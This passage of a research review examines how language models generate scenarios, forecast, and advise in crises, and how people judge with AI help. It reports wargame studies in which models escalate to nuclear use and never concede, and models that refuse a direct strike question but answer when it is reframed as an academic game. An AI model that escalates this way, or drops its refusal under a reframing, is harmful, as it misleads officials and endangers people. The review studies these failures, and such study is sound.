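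Asking a model repeatedly can still produce rare ideas, though slowly. If the true explanation has a 2% chance of appearing in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once is 18% after ten answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 87% after a hundred. By then the staff would have read the most common explanation dozens of times, which could make it seem better supported than it is.

Rewording the request partly helps. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, one of which told the model to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then do something else. The most effective wordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a clear main idea. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The new wordings also produced many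 more answers that were hard to classify.

Neither of these studies measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of analysts might also favour that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but did not use them because they suspected that an AI had written most of them.

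### Scenarios checked against later events

A direct test of a set of scenarios would be to wait and see whether events match any of them. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) ran a version of this test retrospectively, using a program with explicit rules and no language model. An analyst specifies which actions are possible, what conditions they require and what each country wants. The program then looks for every distinct outcome that a limited number of events could produce, and writes one scenario for each. No two scenarios can be the same story in different words, because each must end with a different combination of wars.

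In one test, the researchers used a large database of news events to describe the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight scenarios, which between them put five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries at war. Each of the three wars that broke out among these countries in the next five years appeared at the end of a scenario. In another test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea, but not the production stoppages that followed in January 2024.

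Someone who picked five of the fifteen pairs at random would have about a 2% chance of including three particular ones. But some pairs were already far more hostile than others in 2021, so an informed person would not have picked at random. The researchers also built the program after the wars, so knowing what had happened could have influenced their choice of countries and rules.

Researchers could test language models in the same way, using events from after the models' training. They would need to fix the number of scenarios in advance, because a model could otherwise list all 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of war and peace for the fifteen pairs, which would give perfect coverage but be useless. Abdelwahed and colleagues also cite research that found AI-written scenarios often contradict themselves, which researchers would not detect by counting hits alone.

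### How well models forecast

There is much more evidence on whether models can judge the likelihood of outcomes that someone else has listed. Judging likelihood is closer to selecting scenarios than to covering the range of them, but it matters if officials also ask the model which of its scenarios to take seriously.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well AI models and people predicted which of thirty technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had started after the models' training ended and were still raising money, so no model could have memorised the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which would raise more. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0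 is no relation. The correlations for the human evaluators, who included 346 managers and three trained investors, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The best model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, and the best person about 60%.

Averaging several forecasters, or combining people with models, did no better than the best model alone. But the test covers only thirty projects of one kind, whose success depends on the choices of thousands of small backers, and models are trained on a lot of text about what such people like. Whether a neighbouring country attacks the minister's may instead depend on a decision that a few people make in secret.

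ForecastBench, an ongoing competition, includes political questions and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are now statistically level with them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions from prediction platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

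*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects to that old baseline. It adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying market prices. On many of these questions, the systems can see the current price on a prediction platform, which is itself a forecast. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

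The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but an independent analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), supports its point about prices. The analysis examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown. None clearly beat it, and neither did the superforecasters' median. A government's question about a border crisis may have no market price, so it is uncertain how much of this accuracy would remain without one.

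Another competition, on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier and had already shrunk to 1.25 by the spring of 2026, although Good Judgment's reply cites Metaculus for the view that the professionals win "by a large margin". A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more systems made the combined forecast worse.

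On ordinary forecasting questions, the best systems are about as accurate as the best people. But the minister's question is conditional, because the answer depends on what the minister does. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

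Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official who is choosing a policy. In a hypothetical set of twenty past troop build-ups, ministers sent a brigade to the border in the ten most alarming cases, and three ended in attacks. They sent none in the ten calmer cases, and one ended in an attack. A forecaster could correctly say that attacks are three times as common when a brigade is sent. But if five of the alarming build-ups would have ended in attacks without a brigade, sending one prevented two of them. The minister needs to compare what happens with and without a brigade in the same build-up, but the historical record contains only one of those outcomes. Alexander describes a plan to test models on such comparisons with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

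Accurate forecasts are also little evidence that a model can generate a full range of possibilities, because competition organisers supply the possibilities in their questions. A model could give an accurate probability for a show of force and still omit it from a list of explanations.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Several research groups have had language models play national leaders in a crisis to test how readily they use force. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models in those games escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models'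 responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the researchers altered the scenario.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had newer models lead opposing states through nuclear crises over several turns. Payne found that their behaviour fit several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats provoked escalation more often than surrender. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against military forces in a theatre of war, appeared in 95% of the simulations.

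League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected much the same when they put two AI-led nuclear states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis. Instead, the two sides avoided war, and they did so again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

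The escalation that others have found has at least two possible explanations. Panda and Reddie blame the models' training text, which they believe contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises calm down. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may be responsible, but admit that they did too few runs to settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's, since their players at first had no set goals and could describe any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu.

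Even a few runs can show that the two sets of games differ. If nuclear use occurred in 95% of games, three games in a row without it would be extremely unlikely. But three peaceful games are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%, so League and Dawson's first two set-ups may be less safe than they seem. To find the cause of the difference, researchers would have to run all four combinations (with or without a set goal, and with a menu or free moves) many times each.

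Details that should not matter can also change a model's choice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models an identical nine-round history of two fictional nations competing for a resource, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

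### From playing leaders to writing for them

A model that makes aggressive moves when it plays a leader won't necessarily write misleading scenarios for one. A player has to pick one move and face the consequences, while a scenario writer describes several courses of events without choosing among them. A leader needs at least one scenario in which a neighbouring country attacks, and a model inclined to escalate is unlikely to leave it out.

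The more serious risk to coverage is that such a model might omit scenarios in which the neighbour backs down. Payne's models never conceded or withdrew, and a model writing as the neighbour's general staff may have the same habit. The peaceful outcomes in League and Dawson's games suggest that models can come up with such moves, at least when nobody has told them to win. A request for "the neighbour's plan to get what it wants" might therefore produce a more warlike set of scenarios than a request for ways the crisis could develop.

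Models that tend to escalate could also write more scenarios that end in war, and readers can easily mistake the share of such scenarios for the likelihood of war. To test for this, researchers could disguise historical crises and have each model play a leader in some runs and list ten possible outcomes in others. The tendency would carry over if the models that played most aggressively also listed the most outcomes ending in war. Researchers could also check whether the lists included the real outcome.

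There is more direct evidence on what models advise when officials ask them for courses of action. Jensen and colleagues had eight models recommend an action to a named state in 151 situations written by experts. In the 76 situations about escalation, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it recommended no escalation in 58%.

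These figures look much lower than Payne's 95%, but a game contains many decisions and a single one can make it nuclear. If players had twenty independent chances to use nuclear weapons, with a 1.9% risk each time, the chance of at least one use would be

1 − 0.981²⁰ ≈ 0.32

A rate of 95% would require a risk of about 14% per decision, so the number of turns could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Models may also behave differently when they advise a state once, without an opponent who responds, than when they lead it through a crisis.

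Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the situations were otherwise identical. The experiment cannot show whether this reflects prejudice or a sensible judgment about how a state with few other means of defence would behave. Three models also recommended nuclear options more often when the text said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

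The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation. A minister who asks once will see one recommendation and its reasons, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

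## Experiments in which people judge with AI forecasts, arguments or scenarios

A good list of scenarios may not improve its readers' judgment. A minister's staff might skim it, copy its first entry, or become more confident in what they already thought. To test whether AI material helps, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Several groups have done this, but seldom with scenarios. Most participants received an answer or a forecast, so the results are better evidence about selection than about coverage.

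### Scenario workshops with and without AI

The closest test comes from business. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared four-hour scenario workshops for 32 middle and senior managers at three Taiwanese firms. At one firm, ten managers used whiteboards and sticky notes. At the other two, 22 used an assistant, built on Google's Gemini model, that helped structure their brainstorming, wrote scenario narratives and supplied analytical prompts. Wu did not assign the managers at random, and no firm tried both kinds of workshop.

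| | Traditional workshop | AI workshops (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving forces listed | 14 | 25.5 |
| Strategic options listed | 7 | 12.5 |
| Scenarios written | 3 | 3 |
| Managers' rating of the workshop as an efficient use of time | 3.40 | 4.41 |
| Managers' satisfaction with the insights | 3.80 | 4.27 |

The AI groups' lists were nearly twice as long, but this compares one list with two others. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Wu reports p-values of 0.055 for the driving forces and 0.088 for the options. Both look too low, because with only three workshops, the published averages and spreads imply about 0.23 and 0.28. The firms also faced different strategic problems, and one may have had more to list. Some of the extra entries may have come from the model rather than the managers,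 though they would still count towards coverage if they were good.

The efficiency ratings are clearer, but they are only the managers' impressions. Both kinds of workshop took four hours and produced three scenarios, so Wu did not measure whether AI saved time. The managers also rated the quality of their own decisions, and these ratings were about half a point higher in the AI groups. Like the students in Meissner and Wulf's experiment, they were rating decisions they had just made, and nobody checked how those decisions turned out.

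Managers in both groups described their decision making as more intuitive after the workshop. Their ratings of how rationally they decide fell by 0.93 points in the traditional group and 0.28 in the AI groups. Wu takes this to mean that the AI preserved some analytical rigour. Spending an afternoon with a structured assistant may also have led managers to describe themselves as more structured.

### AI-written futures and personal decisions

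A randomised experiment has tested AI-written scenarios, but on personal decisions rather than policy. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. A language model wrote memories for an older version of the participant who had chosen one of the options thirty years earlier. The participant then talked for at least seven minutes with an aged, animated likeness that spoke in a copy of their voice. Some participants met one future self, some met one for each option, and some also met a third who had taken a path the AI had invented. A control group instead thought the decision over in their usual way.

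Among participants who met only the future self from their first option, 18.4% moved towards that option, compared with 8.1% of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. The researchers call these differences marginally significant, but the counts are small, with seven people against three for the first option and six against two for the second. When participants met both future selves, a balanced pair of scenarios, 34.2% changed their minds, some in each direction, compared with 10.8% of the control group.

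Eight of the 40 people who heard about the invented option chose it, while only one of the 37 in the control group chose anything outside the original two. This is direct evidence that an AI-written scenario can add to the options people take seriously. However, nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so a friend's suggestion might have worked just as well. The researchers had also told the model to show how each path could turn out well. They did not measure whether the new choices were better, and the groups did not differ reliably in how much their indecision eased.

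A minister's staff could face the same problem in a less obvious form. If a model writes a compelling story about a naval blockade as an alternative to sending the brigade, the story makes the blockade more appealing, whatever its merits as a policy.

A prediction can also affect people who never learn what it is. In Naito and Shirado (2026), *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, participants could take one box or both. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. Of 100 participants, 41 took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined what was in it. The "AI" used no real prediction algorithm.

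Naito and Shirado think these people reasoned as if the AI already knew what they would do. Later in the research, participants read vignettes about matters such as a job interview. They gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of choices with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction, so the effect is not specific to AI. The effect might matter when a scenario includes a forecast of the minister's own reaction, but the participants here were playing for a few dollars or imagining a situation, and none read a scenario about policy.

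### Forecasting with a careful or a biased assistant

The best-known experiment on accuracy is reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park, Tetlock and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed data from the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assigned chatbot. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December. After a first message, they could consult the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

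Two of the three chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models. The researchers told the careful assistant to act as a superforecaster by starting from how often similar events had happened, weighing arguments on both sides and giving a range. They told the noisy assistant to be overconfident and to ignore past frequencies. The control group used a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to give forecasts.

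A participant's error was the distance between their forecast and the true value. The researchers limited the influence of extreme answers and divided each error by the control group's standard deviation, to make the questions comparable. The table also shows how far off each assistant was when the researchers asked it directly for a forecast.

| Question | Careful assistant alone | Noisy assistant alone | People's error: control | With careful assistant | With noisy assistant |
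|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
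| **Average** | | | **0.89** | **0.68** | **0.64** |

People's errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the noisy one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants (0.04, p = 0.391) could easily be due to chance. Yet the noisy assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question.

The bitcoin question may be part of the explanation. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people confused the bitcoin network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin, a far smaller number. The median forecast in the noisy group was about 100,000 times higher than in the others, and so closer to the truth. Without this question, the average error is 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the careful assistant (a 41% gain) and 0.47 with the noisy one (a 29% gain), and the careful assistant is reliably better than the noisy one. But the researchers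 decided to drop the question after seeing the data, and the noisy group also did better on the share index and the flights.

The researchers suggest that discussing a forecast with a capable model helps in itself, because it makes people think about numbers and uncertainty. A simpler possibility is that both assistants gave people a rough idea of the answer's size. Few people know how many commercial flights operate worldwide in a day, so even a figure that is 46% too high greatly helps someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. If this is the main reason, the gain would not apply to the minister's question, because everyone already knows that the probability of an attack lies between 0% and 100%.

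The control group is also a problem because its chatbot was both weaker and told not to forecast, so the experiment cannot separate the value of a better model from the value of getting a numerical forecast. No one forecast without a chatbot, and Schoenegger and colleagues concede that all three chatbots could have made people less accurate than they would have been alone, though they think this unlikely. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also notes that the trial does not isolate what caused the gain.

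### Better individuals and a worse group

Schoenegger and colleagues had expected the assistants to make the combined forecast less accurate by pulling everyone towards the same number. They took each group's median forecast for each question and averaged the errors of these medians.

| | Control | Careful assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

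The noisy assistant appears to help the group in the first row and to harm it in the second, which leaves out the bitcoin question. The only firm conclusion the researchers draw is that AI help did not consistently make combined forecasts worse. In the second row, the median forecast of the group with the noisy assistant had nearly twice the control group's error, even though the typical individual in that group was more accurate than one in the control group.

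Both can be true if the assistant replaces the analysts' differing errors with one they share. Suppose that the neighbour has moved 40,000 troops and three analysts estimate 15,000, 35,000 and 85,000. Their errors average 25,000, but the median estimate is off by 5,000. They then consult an assistant that tends to guess high, and their estimates become 50,000, 55,000 and 60,000. Their average error falls to 15,000, but the median estimate, which the head of the office relies on, is now also off by 15,000.

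One remedy is to collect human and AI judgments separately and combine them afterwards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Abels and Lenaerts formed groups of two to sixteen responders. Groups that mixed people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but the people's answers varied more.

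### Later forecasting studies

A pilot by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, included forecasters without AI, so it comes closer to the comparison that Schoenegger and colleagues left out. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley and put them in teams of three, with or without access to one of four language models. Each person gave probabilities for ten questions from Polymarket, a betting site where prices serve as forecasts. Ming later sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

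| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone (average) | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

Ming stresses the very large differences between the styles. People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. But Ming did not assign anyone a style. The nine who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well with any method. The checkers' bad result therefore does not show that people should avoid forming a view before they consult an AI.

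The difference between the groups that Ming did assign is smaller. The three styles average about 0.136, weighted by the number of people in each, against 0.147 without AI. Access to the models made little difference overall, and the models alone did far better than most of the people who used them. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

Another thirty people used a model that Ming had adjusted to ask questions and withhold answers. The share who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%, though with so few people this could be chance. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer did about as well as people without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10, so an office that chose its assistant by popularity would probably rule this one out first.

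In *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025) found similar habits among innovation managers who used ChatGPT to write scenarios. Some delegated the whole task, some looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and some retrieved information to support their own thinking.

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to each other, after which everyone could revise their prediction. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic, more confident and less accurate than before, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

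The design tests whether it is better to ask an AI or a colleague, which a minister might want to know. But all the managers forecast the price of the same share, and if it had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. A larger sample of managers would not fix this. The rise in confidence is more informative because it does not depend on what happened to the share price.

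### People who do worse than the AI they consult

Ming's copiers did worse than the models they copied. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar shortfall with questions that had known answers. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot and could change their answer. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

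Accuracy rose from about 0.56 to 0.69 after people consulted the AI. The 0.69 is a prediction from a regression model, and it matches the observed accuracy of the half of the participants who simply talked to the chatbot. The other half first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers, and they reached 0.73. The observed average over all participants was 0.71, reliably below the AI's own accuracy of 0.75. So the AI helped people a good deal, but they would have done better by copying its direct answer every time.

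The paired arguments resemble what an official might ask for. Overall, they made no reliable difference to accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, though, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. They also followed the AI less across all questions, and because it was usually right, their stated probabilities had worse Brier scores. Arguments for both sides may therefore be more useful when the AI is often wrong, but an official facing a new kind of crisis seldom knows how often the AI is wrong.

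In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 such questions, then spent about twenty minutes checking it online without using other AI systems. They were more confident in the AI's answer after checking it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims leading up to it. An analyst who verifies that the field hospitals exist may likewise feel surer of a model's whole story about an attack. Ten people who did the research without an AI answer got 73% right, about the same as the others.

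The shortfall is common. In a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Writing a list of scenarios is a creation task, while choosing which to act on is a decision task.

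### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked 1,161 participants to answer ten yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning from facts, and to give the probability that each answer was right. Participants could then revise their responses. One group saw nothing new, another saw an AI model's answer, and a third saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy.

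| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |
| AI answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 3.7 points | 8.7 points |
| AI answer and its confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 6.1 points | 14.6 points |

Compared with the control group, people who saw the AI's answer were about 6 points more accurate and 4.2 points more overconfident. Those who also saw the AI's confidence were 7 points more accurate than the control group, which is not reliably more than with the answer alone, and 7.6 points more overconfident. The models gave their answers high probabilities. GPT-4o, one of the three models whose answers people saw, gave its answers an average probability of 94% but got 68% of these questions right.

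A rough calculation shows how much this overconfidence matters. Suppose an analyst always states the third group's average confidence and is right as often as that group was. The analyst's expected Brier score falls from 0.238 before seeing the AI's answers to 0.232 afterwards. If the analyst's confidence had risen only to 69.9%, matching accuracy, the score would have fallen to 0.210, so overconfidence removed most of the potential improvement. By the same calculation, the group that saw only the answer improved more, from 0.234 to 0.221, although it had less information.

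The changes came mostly from people who had been unsure, while those who began with high confidence hardly changed. The results were most troubling when the AI gave a probability of 80% to 90%, which was lower than usual. Its answers then did not improve people's accuracy, but overconfidence rose by 13 points, or 16 if people also saw the AI's probability. People apparently took 85% as a strong endorsement, although the models were right only about half the time when they gave such figures.

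Sun and colleagues also work out when such help leaves people worse off. Extra accuracy helps anyone who only has to give an answer. But if they must also decide how much to stake on it, overconfidence makes them stake too much, and the loss can exceed the gain from accuracy. The minister has to make that second decision, and a staff that is 85% sure of an attack may recommend three brigades where 70% would have justified one. The questions in this experiment were very different from the minister's. They had definite answers, and participants saw only a "yes" or "no", without a rival explanation. A list of alternatives might make people less sure, as Heuer hoped, but this experiment did not test one.

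### Sameness among people who use one assistant

People who consult the same model often give similar answers, just as different models do, as the previous section described. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed five experiments by Lee and Chung in which participants thought of gifts, toys or new uses for household objects, with or without ChatGPT, and each submitted one idea. Lee and Chung had found that participants who used ChatGPT submitted better ideas. Meincke and colleagues scored how similar the ideas were to one another.

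People who used ChatGPT produced significantly less varied ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that when participants had to invent a toy from a fan and a brick, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% from people who worked unaided. Nine people who had never met named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". According to Axios' *Study* (2025), participants who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's.

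When an assistant leads its users to submit similar answers, the group can lose the benefit that each user gains. Suppose ten analysts work independently on the troop movement, and each has a 20% chance of listing a show of force as an explanation. The chance that at least one of them lists it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten instead submit the same answer from one assistant, which has a 40% chance of including that explanation, each analyst's chance of listing it doubles, but the office's chance falls from 89% to 40%. Real users copy less completely and the assistant's answers vary, but the example shows why an office cannot judge an assistant by asking each user whether it helped.

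Some of the sameness came from the users, many of whom typed similar requests, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The researchers recommend varying the requests, using several models and starting from human ideas. One of the five experiments showed no clear loss of variety, perhaps because the task allowed little variety to begin with. The format probably mattered too, since people who are allowed to submit only one idea will tend to pick the assistant's first or best.

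A large experiment by Ashkinaze, Gilbert and colleagues (2024) had the opposite result. More than 800 people from over 40 countries read creative ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants and then wrote one of their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more or less creative. The results most likely differ because these participants could not ask the chatbot to do the task and had to think of another idea themselves. An office could imitate this by circulating a model's list of explanations and asking each analyst for one that is not on it.

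### Which outcomes improved

The table compares these results. A dash means that the researchers did not measure the outcome or that the task had no right answer.

| Experiment | Range of ideas or options | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Longer lists, from three workshops | – | – |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | More people chose an unlisted option | – | – |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | – | Better than with a weaker chatbot | – |
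| Ming | – | Little change on average | – |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | – | Worse | Higher |
| Recchia and colleagues | – | Better than unaided, worse than the AI | Higher after research, even when the AI was wrong |
| Sun and colleagues | – | Better | Rose more than accuracy |
| Meincke and colleagues | Narrower across users | – | – |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Wider across readers | – | – |

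None of these experiments measured both range and accuracy, and those that scored accuracy fixed the question in advance. Nobody received a longer list of explanations and then had to find the true one. Researchers could test this without much difficulty using closed accident investigations. They could give some analysts a model's list of explanations, others a colleague's list and the rest only extra time, and ask everyone for probabilities before and after. They could then count how often an analyst's list gained the true cause, how often the analyst then chose it, and how often an analyst who had been right switched to one of the new entries.

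## Experiments that vary when and how people see the AI's alternatives

If people rely on an AI's answers too readily, an office might fix this by changing the procedure rather than the model. It could ask analysts for their own view first, slow them down, show them less of the AI's output, or have the model argue against their view. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with an AI that recommends one answer. None of the experiments below gave people a list of rival scenarios, so they are better evidence on how procedure affects selection than on coverage.

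### Judging before or after seeing the AI

An independent first judgment is one a person records before seeing the AI's answer. To test its value, researchers give one group the case and the AI's answer together. The other group answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars saw an AI's findings. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside those that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start, and eight saw it only after making their own diagnosis. The researchers used the majority view of 10 to 13 experts, who had labelled the same images earlier, as the right answer.

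| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearest findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearest findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Diagnosing before they saw the AI gave the radiologists some protection from its mistakes, but also made them less likely to benefit when it was right. It also preserved some variety in their diagnoses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.49 among radiologists who diagnosed first and 0.55 among those who saw the AI from the start. That variety is useful to an office that compares or averages its analysts' views.

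However, radiologists who had committed themselves rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They should probably have revised more. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever the two disagree. The AI was right about 94% of all findings and these radiologists about 90%, and they still disagreed with it on 11%. If *x* is the share of those disagreements in which the AI was right, then

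0.94 − 0.90 = 0.11 × (*x* − (1 − *x*)), so *x* ≈ 0.68

The radiologists had thus kept their own answer in many cases where the AI's was better. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged (6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, and cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more even though the reversal improved the result.

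An analyst who has labeled a page "exercise" may likewise treat a model's case for an attack as something to rebut. An office could record both judgments and have a third person settle disagreements. In the X-ray experiment, a third person would have had to settle more than 68% of the disagreements correctly to do better than always siding with the AI.

The groups were small, and the overall difference in accuracy (91% against 90%) could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a radiologist who left every answer at its default of "no" would have scored 93%, since only 7% of the findings were present.

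The results were more encouraging for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups reported it almost equally often (67% and 65%), whereas for other findings the rates were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully for themselves when an animal's life could depend on the answer. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and the participants knew that their answers would not affect any real animal's treatment.

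Earlier experiments with lay people also gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues mention one in which recording a first prediction slightly improved accuracy, and another that found no difference. The 2025 experiments by Recchia's and Sun's teams had everyone answer before seeing the AI's output, so they could measure how much people changed their answers but not whether answering first helped.

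### Forcing people to think

Asking for a first judgment is one kind of "cognitive forcing", an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt snap judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave reasons, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the questions.

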